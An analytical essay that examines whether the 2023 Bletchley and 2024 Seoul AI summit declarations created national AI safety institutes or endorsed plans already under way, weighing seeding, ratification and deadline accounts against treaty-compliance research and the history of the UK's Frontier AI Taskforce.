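# Did the Bletchley and Seoul declarations create AI safety institutions or endorse national plans already under way?

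## What the Bletchley and Seoul declarations say about institutions

AI safety institutes are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Britain announced the first on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later, at the first international summit on AI safety. The United States announced its own in the week of that summit, and Japan and Singapore had followed by the time of the second summit in May 2024. Governments agreed a declaration on AI at each summit. Because the institutes and the declarations appeared at about the same time, many accounts credit the declarations with creating the institutes. Critics answer that governments had already taken the main decisions at home and used the declarations only to endorse them. Much of that dispute is about dates and budgets, but some of it depends on the wording of the declarations, which are only a few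 pages long.

### The two summits and their signatories

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies and laboratories met on the second day.

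South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. They kept Bletchley's division into a small and a large group of governments, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes, but this time the small group met first. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders, who agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU, the same governments that met on the second day at Bletchley. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met in Seoul the next day and agreed a third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Australian government reprinted with the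 other two in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but none of the Seoul texts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, says China refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration. But according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, which could explain why it did not sign the leaders' declaration. The ministers' statement is better evidence of a retreat, since China could have joined it and did not. Brazil and Ireland also dropped out between the two summits, while Mexico and New Zealand joined.

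### What an institute does, and what testing a model means

*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, an article by Kore and Dhawan for the non-profit All Tech Is Human, defines an institute by its work, which is to evaluate AI systems, research how to assess their risks, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. An institute generally has no power to regulate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) divides the work slightly differently, into research, standards and international coordination. The definition is harder to apply to work on standards. Institutes in Japan and the United States draft voluntary procedures, but the equivalent EU body sets standards that feed into binding regulation, so it counts as an institute more because of what it does than because of the type of body it is.

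Testing a model here means finding out what a trained AI system can do that might cause serious harm. The British institute begins with automated assessments, which put hundreds of questions to the model to gauge its abilities quickly. The institute uses the results to decide which areas its red team should investigate, as UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains. The red team's experts try to draw out dangerous capabilities and break the model's safeguards. The third method is the human uplift study, in which novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and researchers measure whether they do better than people using ordinary tools such as internet search.

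UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* says that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates", so a good result does not amount to approval. It also says that the institute keeps some findings secret because the material is sensitive. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute who doubt how much the tests reveal, because developers can train a model on the test questions, and a small change to a product can alter its behaviour enough to make an earlier evaluation irrelevant.

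### The legal standing of a declaration

The title of an international document does not determine whether it is binding. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no binding obligation, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, but the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. A document's status depends on the parties' intention, which lawyers look for in the wording. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, lists non-binding equivalents for treaty terms: "will" for "shall", "commitments" for "obligations", and "participants" for "parties". The US government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* also tells negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and to prefer phrases like "intend to".

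By these tests, neither declaration is close to being a treaty. A government that endorsed both and then did nothing would not have broken international law. The word "shall" appears in neither, and the leaders at Seoul call themselves "participants". The published Bletchley text lists the countries "represented" but has no signature block, although British ministers told Parliament a week later, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that 28 governments had signed it. Neither document specifies a sum of money, a secretariat, a duty to report or a means of enforcement.

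It might still have suffered politically. The Department of Justice Canada accepts that a declaration can have political or moral force, and the American guidance says the same of non-binding texts in general. The lack of legal force also does not by itself stop governments from founding a new body. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of international instruments, classes the United Nations' recent work on AI as soft law too, yet records that the General Assembly established a scientific panel and a standing dialogue on AI by resolution in August 2025. The General Assembly can house a new body within the United Nations, but leaders at a summit have no such organisation, so a national government has to set up and fund a national institute itself.

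The ratification view holds that the Bletchley and Seoul declarations approved national plans that governments had already decided on. This is the everyday sense of "ratify". The United Nations' 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound by a treaty. That process follows nearly the opposite order, because governments negotiate and sign the text first, then seek approval at home, and then ratify. No state could ratify either declaration in that sense. The rival seeding view holds that the declarations caused institutions to exist that would otherwise not have existed, or not in that form.

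### Bletchley: public capability and a research network

The word "institute" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. Most of its verbs express attitudes, such as "welcome", "recognise", "note", "affirm" and "encourage". The strongest is "resolve", which the governments use four times: to work together, to intensify and sustain their cooperation, to support a network of scientific research, and to sustain a global dialogue. None of these resolutions is about a national body.

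Two passages come closest to addressing institutions. The first is in a shared agenda under which each country is to build its own risk-based policies. The governments say these policies include company transparency, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research". That last phrase could cover a new institute, a few engineers hired into an existing regulator or a grant to a university laboratory. The same agenda item allows approaches to differ with national circumstances.

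The second passage is the resolution to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" (frontier AI being the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The governments expect this research network to include both existing and new collaborations and to run partly through existing international forums. In the Chair's Summary, the British hosts connected the declaration's language on shared science with an international scientific report on AI risks, rather than with a network of institutes like the one the Seoul signatories later proposed.

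Kore and Dhawan write that the concept of an AI safety institute was "first introduced and formalised through the Bletchley Declaration", but the concept appears nowhere in the text. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with their own history of the model, which they trace to a British taskforce of April 2023, seven months before the summit. CSIS makes a weaker but more defensible claim, crediting the summit rather than the declaration with establishing the idea of an institute. The idea did make its international debut at Bletchley Park that week.

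CSIS makes a similar slip, though, when it describes the declaration as calling on developers to submit their frontier models for safety testing. The governments affirm that developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, and encourage "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about developers' plans, but they do not ask developers to submit models to anyone. The plan for governments to take part in testing came in a separate document the next day.

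### Seoul: support for efforts under way

AI safety institutes existed by May 2024, and the Seoul Declaration mentions them explicitly. In the first sentence of paragraph 4, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to "create or expand" such institutes, research programmes and other suitable bodies, including supervisory ones. The word "create" may be why people remember this sentence as a call for new institutes, but it refers to efforts that governments had already begun, and the leaders do not ask anyone to start new ones. The list of bodies is also so broad that it would already cover a country with a research programme and no institute.

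The leaders use stronger verbs in the two paragraphs after paragraph 4, where they "call for" more international cooperation and then "advocate for" policy frameworks. They could have opened paragraph 4 the same way if they had wanted to urge every participant to found an institute.

This wording partly supports the view that the declarations endorsed plans already under way. It shows that the signatories presented the creation of institutes as in progress by 21 May 2024, but not what had started that work. An effort described as "ongoing" in May could equally have begun because of the Bletchley summit the previous November, because a minister wanted something to announce in Seoul, or for reasons unrelated to diplomacy.

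In the annex, the Statement of Intent, the same leaders again praise work already done or under way when they "commend the collective work" to create or expand public institutions. But they also state a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The wording is weak, but the network did not yet exist, and this is the only place in the Seoul leaders' texts where they propose a new institutional arrangement. They also list steps that cooperation "may include", such as jointly creating evaluations and sharing information about models.

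Other accounts soon put the phrase in firmer terms. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), said the agreement "committed nations to work together to launch" the network. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported an agreement to launch one, and the Atlantic Council (2024) wrote that the Statement of Intent "establishes" it. The press release was a fair forecast, since the network first met in San Francisco that November, but it misreported an ambition as a commitment.

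The ministers' text of 22 May has more than twice as many signatories and presupposes even more about existing institutions. The ministers affirm the "unique role" of AI safety institutes and plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". At the time, the British government could name four institutes, its own and those of the United States, Japan and Singapore. Most of the 27 countries must have relied on the words "or other relevant institutions". The ministers write "we are committed" about access to AI resources, AI education and progress in AI technology, but never about institutes or testing.

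| Text | Agreed by | On institutes | On what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No mention; "public sector capability" as part of an agenda | Support for a research network; another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support for existing and ongoing efforts | Cooperation through networks between institutions |
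| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Praise for work to create or expand them | Ambition to develop an international network |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Affirmation of their "unique role" | Plans to share datasets, work on testing guidelines and identify thresholds of severe risk |

### What else governments announced in the same weeks

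Much of the credit given to the Bletchley Declaration belongs to *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the British chair issued on 2 November 2023, the day after the declaration. It sets out the conclusions of a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China. Unlike the declaration, it mentions the British institute, describing it as Britain's "contribution to this collaboration". The governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing", and Britain says it will work through its institute to help other countries develop their own capability. This British promise is the closest the Bletchley papers come to a commitment to spread institutes abroad, but it does not say that other countries should found them.

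Three documents describe the same session that day, but the strength of the promise varies between them. In the testing statement, governments "plan" to invest. In the Chair's Summary, countries "committed" to developing state-led evaluation. The closing press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), describes a "shared ambition".

The launch of the British institute was separate from the declaration and the testing statement. It was a national decision that Sunak had already made public in his speech of 26 October, a week before the summit. The American institute was also a national decision, which the US government announced in the week of the summit, two days after President Biden's executive order on AI. The British government's press release presents the testing statement as building on the declaration and the institute as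 a separate step forward. In the update to Parliament, ministers went through the measures that the attendees had agreed before adding that "we also launched" the institute, where "we" is the British government.

The press release also includes reactions from other governments. Canada and Japan welcomed the British institute. Germany took note of it and looked forward to exploring cooperation. France offered the resources of its existing programmes, and Singapore agreed that its media and technology regulator would work with the British institute on tools for evaluating models. Only the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke of a safety institute in her own country, and none of the other governments quoted promised to found one.

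The pattern recurred in Seoul. President Yoon announced in his opening speech that South Korea was working to set up an institute, as Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported. Sixteen companies also published voluntary safety commitments, which the leaders only "note" in their declaration. Yoon's plan was a decision of the South Korean government, but it is easy to mistake for a result of the declaration, because the two came out on the same day and paragraph 4 supports efforts of this kind.

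None of the three Seoul documents mentions the Bletchley Declaration. The leaders build on "the work laid out at the AI Safety Summit", the ministers acknowledge what the summit had begun, and the Statement of Intent singles out the chair's statement on safety testing as its forerunner. The British press release at Seoul described the new agreement as building on the declaration. But in the same release, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said other countries had founded institutes following a "call to arms", by which she meant her own announcement of the British institute.

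## Three accounts of what the declarations did

Donelan's "call to arms" is a claim that other governments founded institutes because of what Britain did in the autumn of 2023. But Britain announced an institute, hosted a summit and secured a declaration that autumn, and people who credit "Bletchley" with the later institutes seldom say which of these they mean. This leaves room for a third account besides the seeding and ratification views. On this deadline view, the summit sped up and shaped national decisions because ministers needed something to announce by a fixed date, and the text they agreed there mattered little.

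Nobody in the dispute uses these three names. Several authors state the seeding view outright, and a few state the deadline view. The ratification view has to be partly reconstructed, because most early critics were objecting to something else.

### The seeding view and the "Bletchley effect"

Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, give the fullest statement of the seeding view. Writing for the think tank Carnegie India a month after the Seoul summit, they say that the concept of an AI safety institute "emerged from" the process that began at Bletchley. Britain launched the first institute, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU soon followed, in what they say "is now being called the 'Bletchley effect'".

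They do not say who was calling it the "Bletchley effect", but Donelan, the minister who had hosted the summit, was one person who did. She used the phrase before the Seoul meeting, in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, when discussing the declaration and the place of AI safety on the international agenda. On the second day at Seoul she applied it to institutes, calling the agreement to link them in a network the "Bletchley effect" in action, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. She used it again in the closing press release, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, where she also mentioned that she had spearheaded the first summit. Five weeks later the Carnegie essay used it for the founding of the institutes. The phrase is therefore a host's description of her own event that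 other people adopted, and its spread is not evidence that the effect exists.

Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, from the autumn of 2024, calls the development of institutes the "most concrete outcome" of the process so far. Its list of seven countries with institutes differs from Carnegie's by including South Korea and France. But Brookings defines the process as one that "comprises" the development and networking of institutes, so calling them its outcome doesn't tell us what caused them. Brookings also says the Seoul Declaration contains an agreement to create or expand institutes, which overstates paragraph 4. Soon after Bletchley, Michael Frank had also credited the summit with institutes in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, counting the launch of the British and American ones among its "major tangible outcomes".

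People who ran the summits also make this claim. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo with 30 authors written before the Paris summit of February 2025, lists the creation of national institutes, "including in the UK and US", among the series' early achievements. One of its four primary authors, Henry de Zoete, was Sunak's adviser on AI. He led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the UK institute, and was Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. Another author, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the international scientific report, which the memo also lists as an achievement. Representatives of earlier summits' organisers took part in the workshop behind the memo.

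People in these positions know how the decisions came about, but they also have an interest in the summits looking productive. The memo's list of institutes includes no dates or recollections connecting them to the summit. Its claims about the summits' role are also inconsistent. The executive summary leaves the institutes off its list of achievements, the introduction credits the summits with "the establishment" of the institutes, and the conclusion says only that the summits inspired their creation.

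All four sources credit a summit or a process, and none credits the wording of a declaration. A defender of the seeding view therefore has to explain how a text that contains no request to found an institute could lead to one. The Carnegie essay suggests a way, partly by example. Mohanty and Bharadwaj were campaigning for an Indian institute, and they cited India's signing of the Seoul ministerial statement as a sign of "political appetite" for one. They also argued that founding an institute would keep India involved in later talks. A government that signed with no plan in mind could similarly come under pressure at home from people who cite its signature. It might also want an institute to represent it in the network.

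I think this is the best case for the seeding view, and it makes the limited wording less of an obstacle. The Bletchley Declaration never mentions safety institutes, yet Mohanty and Bharadwaj write that it endorses the idea of them. Advocates can evidently make some use of a declaration's reputation even when its text offers little support.

The view's own holders describe another cause, which weakens their case. Mohanty and Bharadwaj begin their history with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which they say spurred policymakers to address the risks of AI. Brookings says the same and lists what governments did next: the EU extended its AI Act to general-purpose models, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, and China regulated generative AI. The same concern could have led to both the summits and the institutes, in which case the two would appear together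 even if neither caused the other.

### The ratification view, pieced together from its critics

The usual complaint in late 2023 was that the governments at Bletchley had agreed to very little. Readly's *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?* (2023), a magazine article, compared the event to an academic conference and called it a "talking shop". Meyer's Fortune article from the day, *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* (2023), gave a similar but kinder verdict. *Bletchley Declaration Deemed More Show Than Substance* reported an open letter in which 11 representatives of civil society groups urged politicians to deal with the harm that existing AI systems do.

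Calling the declaration empty does not explain where the institutes came from, and the letter was about which risks governments should regulate, so neither amounts to the ratification view. Two other sources come closer. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* found the summit "light on concrete action" and, in passing, identified the new British institute as "the Former AI Taskforce". This is the relabelling charge, though the magazine did not press it. Taylor Wessing's *The AI Safety Summit*, a law firm article, noted that the declaration stopped short of calling for specific regulation, in line with the British government's White Paper from earlier that year. On this reading, the host got other countries to sign up to what it was already doing. Yet the same article singles out the pledges to establish British and American institutes as significant, which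 gives the seeding view some support.

The ratification view, reconstructed from these pieces and from the texts, is that the declarations endorsed national plans already under way. Its evidence is that Britain had its taskforce and the United States its executive order before the Bletchley summit opened, and that paragraph 4 of the Seoul Declaration reads like an endorsement. Both would be unsurprising if governments generally sign what they already intend to do.

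Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the classic argument for that general claim in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*. They argue that most treaties ask for "only modest departures" from what states would have done without them, so states have little to gain by cheating. They were answering scholars they call the managerial school, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though they are rarely punished for breaking them, and concluded that international cooperation does not need much enforcement. Downs and his co-authors accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion.

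They illustrate this with the story of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has hurt her district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, finds few in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that an orchestra that rarely rehearses can avoid mistakes by playing easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments also choose their treaties, so a good compliance record may only show that they chose easy commitments.

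Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the agreement. Because nobody can observe that counterfactual, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation on the day of signing or a projection of the trend in the years before as a rough substitute.

Almost every later institute looks like a departure from the state of affairs in early November 2023, but many may not look like departures from the trend since ChatGPT, because governments were adding AI staff and AI policies throughout 2023. The depth of the Bletchley Declaration is close to zero against either baseline, because a government could satisfy it by doing nothing new.

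The argument applies only partly to the declarations, for two reasons. Depth measures what an agreement requires, and an agreement may prompt a government to do more than it requires. The argument also concerns treaties that restrain behaviour such as raising tariffs, where each side gains by cheating while the other keeps its word. In the paper's worked example, both countries start from tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty to cut them by 5 per cent holds if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A country that founds a safety institute, by contrast, gains expertise whether or not other countries follow, and has no obvious reason to cheat. The lack of enforcement in the declarations is therefore weaker evidence against them than it would be against a tariff treaty.

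### The deadline view

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, appears on both sides of the argument about Bletchley. The Readly article quotes him among the sceptics, saying that "summit" was the wrong word because it suggests leaders staying up until four in the morning over a text with legal force. But in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, written after he attended the first day, he defends the event while conceding that both of its agreements were "relatively thin on detail". He defends it because deadlines "and the need to generate activity for them matter in bureaucracies", and he counts large technology companies as bureaucracies.

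A summit gives governments a deadline. Once the date is set, a minister asks what there will be to announce, and officials who have been working on a proposal for months gain a sponsor for it. If the proposal needs a name and a budget, it gets them by that date. This does not depend on the wording of the final communiqué, which may matter very little.

Martin applies the idea to the United States. Some newspapers had reported that Washington "upstaged" the British summit by publishing its own AI policy on the eve of the event. In a more optimistic country, he suggests, the press might have described a smaller power's initiative "acting as a forcing function for the world's superpower". The policy's release days before the summit is consistent with both readings. The Americans may have been following their own schedule and taken the opportunity to show it, or the summit may have hurried them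 along. Martin infers his version from the timing and does not report hearing it from any American official.

The memo on the summit series also calls the summits "a forcing function" in its conclusion, saying that they pushed companies to take frontier AI safety more seriously and prompted governments to put mechanisms in place. Its clearest example is from Seoul, where governments got companies to promise to present their plans for managing risk at the next summit, in Paris, which gave the companies a deadline. The memo has no comparable example of governments promising to create institutes by a set date. It also warns that meetings every six months, without enough time to prepare, could become repetitive and lack substance.

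Governments can also copy a model they see at a summit. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to another policy diffusion. Sunak claimed some credit for it at Seoul when, after recalling the launch of the British institute, he said that "numerous countries followed suit". A government could have copied the British institute without signing anything, so copying fits poorly with the seeding view, at least in the form that credits the declarations.

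How much the others copied is uncertain, but they evidently copied the name more than the design. In a comparison for CSIS, Frank finds that the first two institutes had different jobs from the start. The American one was to turn an existing risk framework into practical guidance that could support federal rules, while the British one was to do research on the frontier and share what it learned. Mohanty and Bharadwaj point out that Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre and that the EU's AI Office, unlike the British institute, has legal powers.

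The deadline view has the most plausible mechanism of the three accounts, and it explains why so much appeared within a few days. Besides the American measures, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023. But the measures would also have appeared close together if several governments had nearly finished their work and merely chose a convenient week to publish it. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how far along each plan was when the people drafting it first heard about the summit.

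### Do agreements screen or constrain?

All three accounts face a problem familiar from research on treaties. Governments choose which agreements to join, so those that join differ from the rest before they sign anything. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug, and mostly the sick do. When the doctors later compare the health of the two groups, they cannot separate the effect of the drug from the effect of having been ill. Doctors can avoid this problem by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign countries to treaties that way.

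Von Stein's case is Article VIII of the treaty of the International Monetary Fund, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than other members. Von Stein looked at how the same countries behaved before they signed. About four years before signature, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. In those four years, future signatories behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. This pattern fits the Fund's usual practice of encouraging members to sign once their restrictions have largely gone.

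To correct for this, she used a model with two linked equations. A government signs if wγ + μ is greater than zero, and it restricts payments if xβ + ε is greater than zero. Here w and x are factors that researchers can measure, such as economic growth, and γ and β are their weights. The terms μ and ε are factors that researchers cannot measure, such as a government's commitment to sound policy. An ordinary comparison is fair if μ and ε are unrelated. But von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 between them for signatories, meaning that governments with hidden reasons to sign also tended to have hidden reasons not to restrict payments. This selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that a standard model finds. The remaining effect was a difference of 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing after that. She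 concluded that Article VIII mainly screens for countries that would have behaved well anyway.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same issue of the journal, partly on statistical grounds. They argue that one variable in von Stein's model predicts signature almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable, and that much of the gap between the two studies comes from choices other than the correction for selection, such as how to handle time. When they changed only that correction in her model, the effect fell from 13.7 to 9.8 percentage points in the first year and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found effects close to Simmons's original ones.

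Their other two points matter more for the AI summits. An agreement can both screen and constrain its signatories, so evidence that the willing signed first does not rule out a later effect on them. Good behaviour before signature may also be an effect of the agreement, if governments were preparing to join. *Before Ratification*, an article on the timing of treaty effects, adds that a state that wants a treaty to enter into force can change its own policy first to encourage others to ratify. The declarations did not have to enter into force, but a host that wants other countries to create institutes has a similar motive for creating its own first. An institute that predates a declaration is therefore not necessarily independent of it.

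Even so, Simmons and Hopkins's argument supports the seeding view less than it seems to. They hold that treaties constrain governments because ratification takes political effort and because breaking a legal promise damages a government's reputation more than dropping an announced policy. Neither declaration needed ratification or made a legal promise. The declarations were also poor screens in von Stein's sense, because screening works only when joining requires enough to deter half-hearted governments, and signing at Bletchley required almost nothing.

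The hosts invited countries with AI companies, research or diplomatic weight, and such countries are also the most likely to want an AI safety institute. A simple comparison of signatories with other countries would therefore attribute to the declarations a difference that came from who was invited.

Suppose 20 countries sign a declaration and 8 of them have an institute two years later. Suppose also that 6 of those 8 had decided on their institutes before the text existed. A minister could say that 40 per cent of the signatories acted on the declaration, but it can account for at most 2 of the 8 institutes, because only 2 of the 14 signatories without an earlier plan founded one.

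Even 2 is an upper limit on the number of institutes the declaration created. Suppose 14 similar countries did not sign and had no plan either, and 1 of them founded an institute anyway. The best estimate of the declaration's effect would then be one institute. The deadline view might explain more institutes with the same invented figures. If 3 of the 6 early deciders decided after their invitations arrived, the summit could have prompted them even though the declaration did not. The upper limit also applies only to whether an institute exists. The text might have led all 6 to make their institutes larger or give them different work. If someone documented those changes, they could support the seeding view, which covers institutes that would not have existed "in that form".

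### Where the three accounts part

The accounts disagree on four matters that evidence could in principle settle.

| Question | Seeding view | Ratification view | Deadline view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had governments decided before? | Little beyond a general concern about AI | The body, its purpose and its money | A direction, with details left open until the summit approached |
| What changed at the summit? | Governments without plans adopted them, in terms close to the text | Names and publicity | Timing, size and form, with announcements just before or during the event |
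| What would have happened without it? | Several institutes would not exist, or not in that form | The same institutes at about the same time | Many of the same institutes, but later or smaller |
| What survived a change of government? | Institutes in signatory countries, because successors honour the text | Institutes that still have support at home | Institutes that gained a budget or legal basis of their own before attention moved on |

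The most useful dates for identifying prior decisions are when a government learned of the summit and when it first saw a draft of the text. The date of signature is the wrong dividing line, for the reason Simmons and Hopkins give. A decision made before the first date fits the ratification view, and one made between the two fits the deadline view. Only later decisions can be effects of the text. "Decision" is a loose word, though, since it can mean a speech, a budget line or a signed lease, and a government may take these steps many months apart.

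It is harder to establish what changed at the summit. Every government listed as attending Bletchley also agreed to the declaration, so nobody can isolate the declaration's effect by comparing attendees that agreed with attendees that refused. China stayed out of the Seoul texts, but it is too unusual to serve as a control. The evidence has to come from documents instead. A funding request that cited a paragraph of the declaration would support the seeding view, while a memo about what the minister could announce on 1 November would support the deadline view.

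Martin writes that the alternative to Bletchley was nothing, because Britain had not won the event in a competition and no better summit was planned. That is persuasive about the international conversation but much less so about national institutes, because ChatGPT would still have alarmed the same ministers and the domestic measures on Brookings' list had begun without a summit. The most informative cases would be countries with a serious interest in AI that the hosts left out, but there are few of them.

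Research on whether binding treaties survive a change of government gives the seeding view little support. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that a shift in the executive's partisan orientation, to the left or to the right, affects whether a country complies with its legal commitments to open its capital markets. Von Stein reached a similar conclusion about Article VIII, which seems to constrain a government little once the conditions that led it to sign have changed. If a new government can disregard a treaty, it should find a declaration even easier to disregard.

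The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, admits that he and others underestimated how quickly political priorities would change. They went to Paris in February 2025 expecting governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley, and found that the organisers had pushed discussion of risk to the margins. Yet he also treats the British and American institutes as working bodies with the strongest technical expertise in the field, so at that point they were still operating despite the summits' shift away from risk.

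An institute's survival under a new government is better evidence of what sustains it than of what created it, because that government can close an institute that a declaration created or keep one that a declaration only endorsed. The strongest evidence for the seeding view would be a country that had no plan before the summit, founded an institute after signing, and kept it under a new government that cited the declaration as its reason.

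## Britain: the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute

The British government decided to hold the summit, told other governments about it and sent them the first draft of the declaration. The dates when they learned of the summit and saw the draft are therefore less useful for judging Britain's motives than for judging theirs. Britain had also already set up the unit that became the institute, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. From June 2023, ministers planned the taskforce and the summit side by side.

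| 2023 | Taskforce and institute | Summit and declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Ministers give the taskforce £100 million | |
| 12 June | Sunak announces that three companies have pledged access to their models | He presents the summit as part of the same strategy |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair | |
| 4–7 September | The taskforce changes its name and reports on its first 11 weeks | Formal talks with other countries begin |
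| 22 September | The deputy prime minister says he wants the taskforce to become permanent | |
| 19 October | | The press reports on a draft communiqué |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the institute | |
| 1 November | The institute's founding paper is ready for the printer | 28 countries and the EU agree the declaration |
| 2 November | The institute opens | A smaller group agrees to work together on testing |

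### A taskforce for building and adopting AI

The government first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in an update of its foreign and defence strategy. Its announcement of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, set out the budget and purpose. The taskforce would work on foundation models, which are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data, like those behind ChatGPT. Sunak and Donelan modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and it reported directly to the two of them.

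Safety was one of the taskforce's purposes, but not its first. The taskforce was to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models and spread their use across the economy. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on procurement for public services, where it expected the first pilots within six months. Its case was mostly economic, and included research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. It treated safety largely as a condition of adoption, since businesses and the public would not use systems they did not trust. Donelan gave safety more weight than the rest of the announcement did, calling safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop" and saying that the taskforce would prioritise them.

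This early history counts against the simplest version of the claim that the institute was just the taskforce renamed. Ministers launched the taskforce in April 2023 to buy AI for public services and make Britain competitive. Soon after the summit, *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said that the British body had gone through several names but that its purpose "has always been the same", to evaluate, discuss and mitigate the risks of AI. That fairly describes the taskforce in the autumn of 2023, when the Center was one of its partners, but not the unit launched in April.

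### Safety first, with a summit in view

The emphasis shifted in June. Sunak had already discussed the risks of AI, including existential threats, with the heads of leading AI companies, who agreed to work closely with the taskforce, according to the UK government's account of the meeting. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He also described a three-part strategy of domestic safety research, a global summit and the use of AI in public services.

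Sunak also said in that speech that the taskforce's £100 million was more than any other government was providing for AI safety. Seven weeks earlier, his government had described that money as funding for infrastructure and procurement. He announced no increase, but now counted the whole budget as safety funding. Ministers repeated the comparison with other countries through the autumn.

Six days later the government named a chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual review of AI research. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said that a key focus for the coming months would be safety research "in the run up to" the summit. Hogarth said he was glad to take on the mission in the lead-up to it. This explicit link to the summit is much better evidence for the deadline view than anything Ciaran Martin could offer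 about the United States, where he had to infer the summit's influence from the timing.

When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, three years of it. By 7 September his team had more than 50 years of combined experience, according to his first progress report for the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which also announced the new name. He had hired Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as research director and Ollie Ilott, from the prime minister's private office, to run the unit. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He planned to expand the team tenfold again, which he could hardly have done in the eight weeks left before the summit, so he was evidently planning beyond it.

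The new name signalled a concern with risks from the most capable models, but the taskforce kept its original jobs. Twelve days after the renaming, in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers still listed those jobs as safety research, stronger national AI capability and public-sector uses of frontier AI.

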